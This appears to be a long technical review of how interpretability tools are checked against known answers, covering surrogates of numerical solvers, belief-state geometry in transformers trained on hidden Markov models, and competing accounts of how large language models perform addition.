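Larger networks can learn to imitate a solver too, and engineers use them as fast replacements called surrogates. They usually test a surrogate on more output from the solver that produced its training data. Patel (2026) points out in *The Symbol of the Surrogate* that this test can't show whether the surrogate has learned the physics or the solver's errors.

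Patel's main example is linear advection, in which a shape moves along a line at constant speed without changing. Any shape is a sum of waves, and under the exact law each wave moves forward and keeps its height. Two common solvers depart from this in different ways. The upwind method, at the time step Patel used, replaces each value by the average of itself and its neighbour on the side the shape comes from. A spike of 0, 8, 0, 0 becomes 0, 4, 4, 0 and then 0, 2, 4, 2, when it should have become 0, 0, 8, 0. The Crank–Nicolson method keeps the height of every wave but moves short waves too slowly. For a wave that repeats every four grid points, one step gives:

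| | Share of height kept | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact law | 1 | 45° |
| Upwind | 0.71 | 45° |
| Crank–Nicolson | 1 | 28° |

Patel tests a surrogate by feeding it one faint wave at a time and measuring the height and movement of the same wave in the output. Gao, Yang and Karniadakis (2026) introduced this kind of measurement in *Spectral Audit of In-Context Operator Networks* for networks that infer the speed of the motion from examples. They compared their network only with the exact law. The network kept the waves' heights, moved them by the right amount and did not mix frequencies, but its response fell quickly to zero outside its training range.

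Patel compares each surrogate with both the exact law and its solver. The result is a number α, which is 0 if the surrogate shows none of the solver's error and 1 if it shows all of it. For the upwind method, it is simply

α = (surrogate's height − exact height) / (solver's height − exact height).

If a surrogate kept 0.855 of the height of the wave in the table, α would be (0.855 − 1)/(0.71 − 1) = 0.5.

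A high α could still be misleading, because neural networks tend to learn slow variations better than fast ones. A surrogate that has only failed to learn the short waves might weaken them just as the upwind method does, and so seem to copy it. To check for this, Patel's twin-scheme test trains two identical networks, one on upwind data and the other on Crank–Nicolson data, and subtracts one network's measurements from the other's. A weakness that both networks share should largely cancel, so the difference would be about zero if that weakness were the whole explanation. Perfect copying would produce a difference that Patel can calculate in advance.

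| Part of the difference | Perfect copying | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Height | −0.2406 | −0.2406 |
| Timing | −0.6845 | −0.6841 |

These are averages over the shorter half of the waves, for five-layer convolutional networks. The result was nearly the same for a Fourier neural operator, a network that adjusts waves directly and can combine information from the whole grid. In both designs, the measured difference was more than 99.8% of the value for perfect copying.

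Both the Fourier neural operator and the convolutional network copied the solver when they were trained on its output. When Patel trained them on exact data, the Fourier neural operator learned the exact motion almost perfectly, but the convolutional network did not. The Fourier neural operator's result also rules out the explanation that these networks copy the solver because they can only represent simple solvers.

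A network would be expected to learn the errors in its training data, since nothing marks them as errors. But they are easy to remove. After Patel trained the upwind surrogate further on 25 exact examples, α fell from 1.000 to 0.008. With more examples, the surrogate's error against the exact law levelled off at about that of a convolutional network trained only on exact data. An α near 0 therefore means that the solver's particular error is gone, but the surrogate can still be inaccurate.

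Patel also tested Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow in which waves can steepen into shocks. When applied once, the surrogates were 5 and 27 times closer to the solvers they had learned from than to a more accurate one. When run for a long time, however, they all smoothed out the flow too much, which hid the differences between them.

Networks do not always copy the solver they are trained on, either. Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, found that networks trained only on a low-accuracy solver can be more accurate than that solver when both run for several steps. They attribute this to the networks' own biases, which can slow the buildup of errors. Such a network could have an α below 0 in Patel's terms. Patel's surrogates had a negative α only after further training on small numbers of exact examples, and it was so close to 0 that the measurement may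 not be reliable.

The Crank–Nicolson method finds all the new values together by solving simultaneous equations. Patel's measurements use only a network's inputs and outputs, so they can't show whether the network does anything similar.

### Looking for the terms of an equation

A physics-informed neural network needs no solver data. It takes a place x and a time t and outputs the value u of the solution there. Training adjusts the weights until the output satisfies the equation and matches the starting and boundary conditions. For Burgers' equation,

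uₜ + u uₓ = ν uₓₓ,

the subscripts stand for rates of change in time and space. The term u uₓ describes how the fluid carries itself along, and ν uₓₓ describes how friction smooths it out.

In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained 36 such networks on 12 equations and looked for each equation's terms in the networks' activations. They calculated the terms from separate, accurate solutions. A probe for the network's own u would succeed even if that u were wrong, because the network's output is a linear function of its last hidden layer.

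They also ran every test on "null" networks, which were either untrained or trained on different equations. A result counted only if it scored higher than 95% of the null networks. For smooth solutions, such as heat spreading from a single warm patch, probes worked almost perfectly on every network, so they could not be used to study the effects of training.

The results were clearer for equations with sharper features. Before training networks on three new equations, the researchers recorded five predictions, and all five held. In a version of Burgers' equation that starts from a single hump, a probe recovered the friction term with an R² of 0.99, compared with a null score of 0.15. It also recovered the term u uₓ, with 0.99 against 0.56, but much of that term could be worked out from the network's output alone. Simple formulas in x, t and the output predicted u uₓ with an R² of 0.84 and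 the friction term with an R² of only 0.36.

Patil and colleagues conclude that the networks encode the terms of their own equation. But a network doesn't need uₓₓ to output u, because the training program calculates the rates of change separately by differentiating the whole network. The friction term might be readable only because the network had to build a steep curve in the right place. Another useful control would be to train a network to reproduce the same solution without seeing the equation. If the term were just as readable there, its readability would come from the shape of the solution rather than from the law.

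The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 dictionary entries on the activations. Some entries followed recognisable features, such as a shock or a moving pulse. When they removed the entry that best matched a feature, 48–49% of the change in the output fell in the 20% of the region where that feature was strongest. When they instead removed entries that changed the output by the same total amount but did not match the feature, the share was 21–26%.

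The effect on the equation was less consistent. In some cases, removing a matching entry made the network violate its equation much more than removing a control entry did, but for one equation, removing the control entry had the larger effect. The dictionary also depended on the SAE's seed. Entries from different seeds were active in similar places, but their directions matched hardly better than those in two random dictionaries (a cosine similarity of about 0.27, compared with 0.255).

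Networks that had failed to solve their equation provide a check on the method. In one of them, a wave was supposed to move at speed 30, and an SAE entry had a correlation of 0.96 with x − 30t. That quantity is almost entirely a measure of time, because x varies only between −1 and 1 while 30t goes up to 30. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the network had learned how the wave moves. Once the researchers accounted for t, the correlation was −0.04.

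### Which reference should a grader use?

Suppose a tool examines Patel's upwind surrogate and reports that it averages neighbouring values. That report is right if the ground truth is the upwind method, but wrong if it is the exact law of advection, which doesn't flatten anything. A tool that reported the exact law would be marked wrong against the upwind method and right against the exact law, even though it missed that the network flattens short waves.

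The process that generated the training data is sometimes a better reference than the physical law or the textbook solver. For the three-weight network trained on the exact solution for a suddenly moving wall, the standard stencil 1, −2, 1 is wrong by about 10%, and the exact solution doesn't specify three weights at all. The learned values depend on which flow the researchers chose for training.

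The planetary data came from Newton's law, but an ellipse describes the same orbits exactly. A grader who accepted only forces would penalize a tool for finding ellipses in a transformer that sees 100 past positions, even if the transformer does use ellipses. Comparing a network with several references, as Patel does, avoids some of these mistakes. This works best when the references make different errors. Two exact descriptions of the same orbit predict the same next position, so predictions alone can't show which one the network uses.

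## Do tools find the optimal beliefs in a network that predicts from hidden states?

A network can predict an orbit well using either of two exact descriptions. Theory is more definite for a random process with hidden states, where the only information the best forecast needs from the past is the probability of each hidden state, given everything observed so far. Researchers can calculate these probabilities for every input and check whether a tool finds them in the network.

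### Updating a belief

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a random process that moves between a fixed set of states, and its next state depends only on the current one. An observer sees only the tokens the states emit.

Suppose a machine is always in state A or state B. At each step it prints a letter, which matches its state 90% of the time, and then switches to the other state with a probability of 20%. An observer with no information gives each state a probability of 0.5. If the machine prints *a*, the observer updates this belief in two steps:

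1. Multiply each state's probability by the chance that it would print *a*. This gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for B. Dividing both by their total, 0.5, gives 0.9 and 0.1.
2. Allow for a switch. The probability that the machine is now in A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

The probability that the next letter is another *a* is therefore 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 ≈ 0.69. If it is *b* instead, the same two steps lower the belief in A from 0.74 to 0.34.

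For any HMM, the update after token x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where η is the row of current probabilities and **1** is a column of ones. Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, starting in one state, emits x and moves to another. The numerator is the joint probability of the token and each new state, and the denominator is the total probability of the token, so this is Bayes' rule. In the example, the numerator is (0.37, 0.13) and the denominator is 0.5, which again gives 0.74 for A.

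### Why the beliefs form a shape

The observer of this machine can never hold certain beliefs. Once the machine has printed two letters, the belief in A always falls in one of four narrow ranges:

| Last two letters | Belief in A |
|---|---|
| *b*, *b* | 0.22–0.24 |
| *a*, *b* | 0.30–0.37 |
| *b*, *a* | 0.63–0.70 |
| *a*, *a* | 0.76–0.78 |

Looking at the last three letters splits each range again, and the splitting continues without end as more letters are included, so the set of possible beliefs is a fractal. This happens because each letter acts as a function that squeezes the whole range of beliefs into a smaller part of it. *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020) plots this on a line for a two-state case. According to *Divergent Predictive States* (2021), repeated updating leads to one particular set of beliefs for any HMM that keeps returning to all its states.

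With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Distances in the triangle matter because, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains, contexts that lead to nearby beliefs also lead to similar predictions about the whole future. Every input has a known point in the triangle, so a tool's results can be checked against an exact geometric target.

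### Finding the fractal in a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the optimal beliefs in small transformers. Their main process, Mess3, has three states, each with its own letter. At each step, the process has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and otherwise moves to one of the other two. It then has an 85% chance of emitting the letter of the state it is now in.

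They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter in ten-letter sequences. Then they fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three correct probabilities. The map's outputs closely matched the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

Several controls support this result. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. A map fitted to beliefs shuffled among the inputs sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so regression alone doesn't produce the fractal. The fractal also became sharper during training.

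But Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that a linear formula converts beliefs about the hidden states in Mess3 into the next-letter probabilities and back. A linear probe therefore can't show whether the network represents those beliefs or only the probabilities it was trained to predict.

Shai and colleagues' other process can separate beliefs from next-bit predictions. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't affect the probabilities for the second, but the observer has to remember it to predict the third. The observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the process's hidden state, many with the same next-bit probabilities. Distances between the beliefs decoded from the transformer matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, and distances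 between next-bit probabilities with an R² of only 0.31.

The regression recovered these beliefs only from the activations of all layers together. This also gave it several times as many inputs as a single layer would, so an untrained network would have been a useful control. A network can drop a distinction before its last layer if that distinction doesn't affect the next token, because later positions can still read it from earlier layers.

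Theory doesn't require the beliefs to be linearly readable, either. Shai and colleagues mention a handmade transformer that predicts this process perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly. If a linear probe failed to find the beliefs in that network, the failure would not mean that the network's forecasts were wrong.

Training a network for longer doesn't always bring it closer to the optimal beliefs. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) repeated the Mess3 experiment with 16 seeds and ten times as many training steps, and the probe's fit kept improving. In a single run ten times longer still, the probe's error eventually rose, then began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer can't represent the optimal beliefs exactly and may settle on an approximation. A simple model of this idea predicted the levelling off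 before it happened, but did not match the measured values.

### A good probe can point in the wrong direction

Shai and colleagues did not test whether their transformer uses the directions that the regression found. Emneby, Yocum and Allen tested this on the same Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026). They compared ordinary regression with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and with distributed alignment search, which chooses directions by the effect of interventions. For each method, they changed the belief along the directions it found and compared the network's output with the correct prediction for the new belief.

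| Method | Error in reading beliefs | Error after changing beliefs | Angle from alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.21 | 89.8° |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |

Ordinary regression read the beliefs about 40 times more accurately than ridge regression did, but changing the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the output. To see why, consider the directions along which the activations vary independently. The weight that a probe gives to each of them is

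covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the ridge penalty. Suppose one direction has a variance of 5 and a covariance of 0.5, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Ordinary regression, with λ = 0, gives them weights of 0.1 and 10. With λ/n = 0.01, both weights are about 0.1. The tiny variations along the second direction may carry some information about the belief, even if the network makes no use of them.

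The ridge result supports Shai and colleagues' main claim because it shows that the network uses a belief-like quantity. But Emneby and colleagues intervened just before the output, on a process where beliefs and next-letter probabilities are interchangeable, so their test doesn't show that earlier layers calculate one belief from another.

### Attention can't follow the textbook update

The textbook update is recursive, because the observer needs the belief after the ninth token to calculate the belief after the tenth. An attention layer handles all positions at once, so no position can read another's finished belief from the same layer. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what attention could do instead. It can calculate how much each token on its own would change the belief about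 the current state, and add up the changes:

constrained belief = π + Σₛ [P(current state | token s) − π],

where π is the belief before any tokens arrive.

In the two-state machine, the latest letter alone moves the belief in A up or down by 0.24. Each further step back multiplies the effect by 0.6, because the machine may have switched since. For the letters *a*, *b*, the sum is 0.5 + 0.144 − 0.24 ≈ 0.40, while the textbook update gives 0.34. Repeated letters make the difference larger:

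| Letters | Textbook belief in A | Constrained belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| *a*, *a* | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| *a*, *a*, *a*, *a* | 0.78 | 1.02 |

The last value can't be a probability, because each *a* adds its full effect even when the observer is already fairly sure of A. A later layer has to correct the sum.

Piotrowski and colleagues found this division of work in one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, a token's effect should be multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step. The attention weights fell with distance at this rate and depended very little on which tokens appeared. For each token, attention added a vector that pointed towards one corner of the triangle. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that looked different from the textbook one but matched the constrained formula. The MLP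 layer then changed it into approximately the textbook shape.

The theory also predicted how many attention heads the network would need. If x is above 1/3, the factor is negative (−0.5 at x = 0.5, for example), so a token's effect should change sign with every step. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head isn't enough. Transformers with one head predicted worse in these cases and formed only part of the correct shape. With two heads, one added the effects of tokens at even distances and the other subtracted those at odd distances.

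Some details remain unexplained. The intermediate shape matched the formula closely when each state emitted its own letter between 20% and 60% of the time, but drifted from it outside that range. The input vectors at the first two positions pointed opposite to the direction the theory predicts, and the researchers don't know exactly how the MLP layer bends the shape. Even so, a tool that did not find the textbook beliefs right after attention in these transformers would be correct.

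Accurate forecasts can't show how a network computes them. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that a transformer with 2.68 million weights learned the recursive update for hidden Markov models. On sequences of up to 20 tokens, the uncertainty of its predictions differed from the exact value by an average of 0.000075 bits, and it stayed close on sequences 2.5 times as long. But a network that adds separate effects and then corrects the sum could produce the same outputs.

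*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-layer transformer, trained on a single three-state HMM, that seems to use only recent tokens. Its output weights almost matched those of a linear predictor given the last eight tokens. A model that uses only recent tokens is hard to distinguish from one that sums over the whole past. If a token's effect is multiplied by 0.55 at each step, as in one of Piotrowski and colleagues' experiments, a token eight steps back has less than 1% of the latest token's effect.

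### From beliefs to a map of the states

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* tests whether a tool can also recover the rules by which the hidden process moves between states. The benchmark uses a hidden Markov model with four states and six tokens at three levels of observability, and the rules for moving between states are the same at each level. In the easy setting, three of the states each emit one particular token at least 72% of the time, while in the hard setting no state emits any token more than 25% of the time.

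X trained 15 two-layer transformers, with five seeds for each of three settings, and stopped each one when its validation loss came within 0.02 nats per token of the best possible (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It then fitted ridge probes to predict the correct beliefs from the activations. The table compares the errors of these probes with those of probes on untrained transformers and on the last four tokens. The error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the correct and predicted probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical.

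| Setting | R², trained | Error, trained | Error, untrained | Error, last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.777 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The probes give no evidence that training created a representation of beliefs. Their R² was 0.925 for the trained transformers, but it was about as high for the untrained ones and higher for the raw tokens.

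To recover the rules, X sorted the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and counted how often the network moved from one cluster to another. The next table shows how far these counts were from the true probabilities.

| Setting | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
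| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 |

Training made a clear difference only in the medium setting, where it lowered the error with every seed. Results from the untrained transformers show that most of the success in the easy setting comes from how easily the tokens reveal the states. A comparison with shuffled labels alone would make that setting look like the clearest success. X repeated the experiment with different rules for moving between states, and recovery again got worse as the states became harder to observe.

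The interventions showed a similar decline. X replaced an activation with one from another sequence and measured how much the output changed. In the easy setting, the change averaged 0.009 if the two activations belonged to the same cluster and 0.236 if they didn't. This difference fell from 0.227 to 0.072 in the medium setting and to 0.002 in the hard one.

X also replaced activations with the centre of a chosen cluster and compared the output with the correct predictions for that state. In the easy setting, the right centre reduced the error from 0.785 to 0.323, while a wrong one raised it to 0.938. In the hard setting, the error was almost the same with the right centre (0.0223) as with a wrong one (0.0228).

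X concludes that the description of the network as moving between four states fails in the hard setting. Another explanation is that the trained networks may not have learned to use the context. According to the published probabilities, even an observer who knew the hidden state would predict the next token only about 0.019 nats better than one who always used the tokens' average frequencies. A network that ignored its input could therefore meet the training target of coming within 0.02 nats of the best possible loss, and the trained networks were on average 0.0190 nats from that loss. Training was short in every setting, with at most 30 passes through 1,200 sequences, which may also be why trained and untrained networks were so similar.

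A sparse autoencoder (SAE) did not help recover the rules. Clustering its dictionary entries gave errors of 0.117, 0.258 and 0.416 in the three settings. These were slightly higher than the errors from clustering the raw activations in the first setting and clearly higher in the other two. X tested only one SAE design, trained for two passes through the data, so this is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

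Five seeds per setting are enough to show large effects, such as the difference between swaps within and between clusters in the easy setting. They give much weaker evidence about small differences or how often networks find an unusual solution. If a quarter of seeds led to a different algorithm, roughly as happened in one of the sorting experiments, five runs would miss it about 24% of the time.

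### Can sparse autoencoders find belief shapes?

X gave the clustering method the number of states and used the true states to label the clusters. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) tried to find belief shapes with less of this information. An SAE represents activations with separate directions, but a belief is a mixture of several possibilities, so individual dictionary entries may cover different parts of one triangle. Someone who read the entries one by one could mistake a single belief for several unrelated concepts.

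Levinson's method groups dictionary entries that span the same few dimensions, then fits a shape with several corners to each group's activity and describes every activation as a mixture of the corners. The test process combined five independent generators: three versions of Mess3 and two "Bloch walks", whose hidden state is a point on a sphere. Each token encoded the outputs of all five, giving 432 possible tokens. A three-layer transformer predicted the next token correctly 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing.

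The method found a separate group of entries for each generator. Linear regression from the groups to the correct beliefs gave these results on new data:

| Generator | R² |
|---|---|
| First Mess3 | 0.89 |
| Second Mess3 | 0.72 |
| Third Mess3 | 0.31 |
| First Bloch walk | 0.55 |
| Second Bloch walk | 0.58 |

The average was 0.61. The method also correctly chose three corners for the groups that matched the Mess3 generators. But these results come from the best of many combinations of settings, and someone studying a network with unknown beliefs wouldn't have these scores to guide the choice. Given X's results, running the same test on an untrained transformer would help show how much of the recovery depends on training.

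Levinson then applied the method to one layer of Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, and found 13 groups with a suitable shape. Three randomly assembled groups, used for comparison, passed the same screening. The main test was whether the mixture of corners predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single entry in the group did. Five of the 13 groups passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of the random groups did.

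A mixture has an advantage in this test because it contains more than one number. The random groups had the same advantage and still failed, but there were only three of them. If random groups passed as often as the other groups, all three would fail about 23% of the time.

Only one of the five successful groups also did well when Levinson steered the model towards a particular corner and had another language model judge the resulting text. That group's corners seemed to stand for first-, second- and third-person writing, although the judge couldn't reliably recognise the second-person corner even in ordinary text. Steering succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 15–36% for the random groups. No one knows the correct beliefs for ordinary text, so Levinson treats these results as preliminary.

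In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) created text with a known hidden state. While a language model wrote, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The active direction was the hidden state, and it occasionally changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A 110-million-weight transformer then learned from the text alone, and a probe recovered the optimal beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49.

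Another transformer learned from text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. Its R² on the original text was still 0.41, so most of the score came from detecting the current direction in the recent words rather than from learning how directions follow one another. The remaining difference disappeared on passages before the first change of direction, where having learned the ring can't help.

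## Do results on small solved tasks carry over to large language models?

Even Jerpelea's transformer, which learned from natural-looking text, is tiny compared with the language models people use every day. Interpretability tools matter most for those larger models, but nobody knows the correct answers to check the tools against. The argument for testing tools on small networks anyway is the one Gupta and colleagues made for InterpBench: if a tool fails there, we have no reason to trust it on a larger model.

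A small network learns one task from clean inputs, and few features compete for space in its activations, whereas a language model uses the same weights for thousands of tasks. A tool can therefore work on a small network but fail on a language model. With zeroed activations, for example, ACDC performed perfectly on compiled networks but poorly on GPT-2. Developers can also adjust a tool until its benchmark score rises without making it better elsewhere.

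Most machine learning researchers worry less about whether benchmark results carry over, because a program that labels more photographs correctly is better at labelling photographs, however it works. InterpBench aimed to provide a similar test for interpretability tools by using networks with known circuits, so that the only remaining doubt would be whether those networks were realistic enough. But the more realistic a test network is, the less certain researchers can be of its algorithm. A higher score on such a benchmark is still evidence for a tool, but it doesn't replace controls and interventions on the model researchers want to understand.

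### Four accounts of addition

Arithmetic can test whether results carry over, because large language models do it and children learn an exact algorithm for it. To add 36 and 59 in columns, we add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The answer is 95, and the intermediate value to look for in a model is the carry. However, many language models read a number such as 36 as a single token and write the answer as one too, so they never receive the digits separately and have to produce both digits of the answer at once.

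In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". The fine-tuned model answered 99.74% of new questions correctly. They then applied the model's output layer to the activations after each earlier layer to see what it would have answered there. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct number.

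A Fourier transform of each layer's effect on the answer scores showed that MLP layers mainly contributed long waves, which favour all numbers near the correct answer, 108. Attention layers mainly contributed short waves, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2 favours even numbers, and one of period 10 can favour 98, 108 and 118. Once the short waves settle the last digit, the long waves only have to give an estimate within 5 of the answer. Filtering the long waves out of the attention layers, or the short ones out of the MLP layers, did not hurt performance.

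The same network trained from random weights used only long waves and was less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues gave it token vectors from a pretrained model, it reached perfect accuracy on the test questions. So a study of addition in networks trained from scratch could have missed half of the method.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without fine-tuning them, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They described the activations for a number *a* with nine quantities: *a* itself, and

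cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With a single value of T, the numbers would lie on a helix, winding around a circle while moving along a line. To test this description, Kantamneni and Tegmark took a sum that GPT-J was working on and replaced the activations for its first number with those for another number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new correct answer by 8.34. Activations rebuilt from the nine helix quantities raised it by 7.21, and activations rebuilt from the nine directions in which the activations varied most raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

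In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position. MLP layers 14–18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, and later MLP layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the "clock" algorithm from modular addition, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. That step would distinguish the clock algorithm from the "pizza" algorithm, which also ends with waves in *a* + *b*.

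Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that large language models do not use a single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the 16 later layers were enough for correct answers. One of these neurons responds when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Another might respond when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the highest-scoring answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

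An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern, counting an overlap of more than 60% as a match. Accuracy on the problems a pattern applied to was about 95%, and switching off all the neurons for that pattern lowered it by an average of 29 points. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of heuristics. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

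*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the answer at about 92. The other uses only the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit, 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude described column addition, including the carried 1. That is a correct way to add, but it is not the method the researchers traced. The description probably comes from the many texts that teach addition, so it would be useless for checking an interpretability tool.

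The table applies each account to the same sum.

| Account | 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| Column addition | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. |
| Fourier features | Long waves favour numbers near 95. Short waves favour odd numbers and numbers ending in 5. |
| Helix | On the circle of 10, 6 and 9 lead to 5. On the circle of 100, 36 and 59 lead to 95. |
| Bag of heuristics | One neuron responds to sums between 90 and 100, another to an even first number, and so on. |
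| Parallel paths | The answer is near 92 and ends in 5. |

None of the four accounts needs a carry, which may be why tools have had so much trouble finding one. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, used distributed alignment search to look for a carry in two models. At the best layer, swapping the supposed carry gave the predicted answer 65% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma 2 2B. *MIB* describes the Gemma results as chance level and the Llama results as faint signs of success. It suggests that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it non-linearly.

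### How far do the accounts conflict?

The helix study by Kantamneni and Tegmark and the heuristics study by Nikankin and colleagues conflict less than their names suggest. Both cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave of period 2, and one that responds to sums between 90 and 100 could be following the peak of a wave of period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons, and the fitted values gave roughly 75% of the performance of the real ones. Nikankin and colleagues accept Fourier features as only one part of a more complex mechanism.

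The remaining disagreement is about whether the neurons form an organised whole. It resembles the dispute over card-shuffling networks, where both teams had described single neurons correctly without explaining how they fit together. GPT-J gets about 1,950 of the 10,000 sums wrong, and testing how well each account predicts these errors could help settle the disagreement.

*Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes a finding by Štefánik and colleagues that a model's accuracy can be predicted from how closely its representation of the answer follows sine waves. This favours the accounts based on waves. The paper also describes two results that are closer to column addition. Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in some models that read a three-digit number as one token. According to another group, errors in ten-digit sums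 tend to be off by one because noise pushes a hidden carry signal across the boundary between two digits. So the carry may reappear once numbers are too long for a single token.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) suggests that different accounts could be right for different models. In networks trained from scratch on addition, how the text is split into tokens determines whether Fourier structure appears. If an answer is split into several three-digit tokens, the network has to add modulo 1,000, and it develops circular representations. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the representation the network learns depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

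Questions about months are closer to the small networks' task, because months repeat every 12, like hours. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, rather than the 12-point circle that modular addition would suggest. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, describes the same kind of calculation in *a geometric calculator*. For a question about months that involves 6 and 8, the model adds the numbers on circles of period 2, 5 and 10, which together represent 14. It then has to convert 14 into the second month. Goodfire supports this account by steering along all the circles at once. However, it steers at many times their natural size, which could push the model outside its normal range.

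Researchers looked for circles here because they had seen them in small networks doing modular addition. This led them to the right kind of structure, but the small networks were a poor guide to which circles a large model would use.

### Which tools lead on real models?

MIB tests tools on four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and on one network trained to contain a known circuit. For the language models it has no list of true edges, so it scores a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one:

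f = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing).

Here "nothing" is the preference that remains when every part is ablated. If the preference is 6 in the whole model, 5 in the circuit and 1 in the fully ablated model, f is (5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.8. MIB averages the distance between f and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so a score of 0 is perfect. For the network with the known circuit, MIB instead uses the area under the ROC curve.

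The version of EAP-IG that varies the network's inputs had the best average scores. EAP-IG is the gradient method that did well on InterpBench. The table shows some of the results for one task, in which the model must name the person who receives something. "Exact patching" makes every swap and measures its effect instead of estimating it from gradients.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
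|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, varying inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching did worse than random scores on the known circuit but best of all the methods on GPT-2, so rejecting it after the small test would have ruled out the best method there. On Qwen, though, it did poorly, as the small test had suggested.

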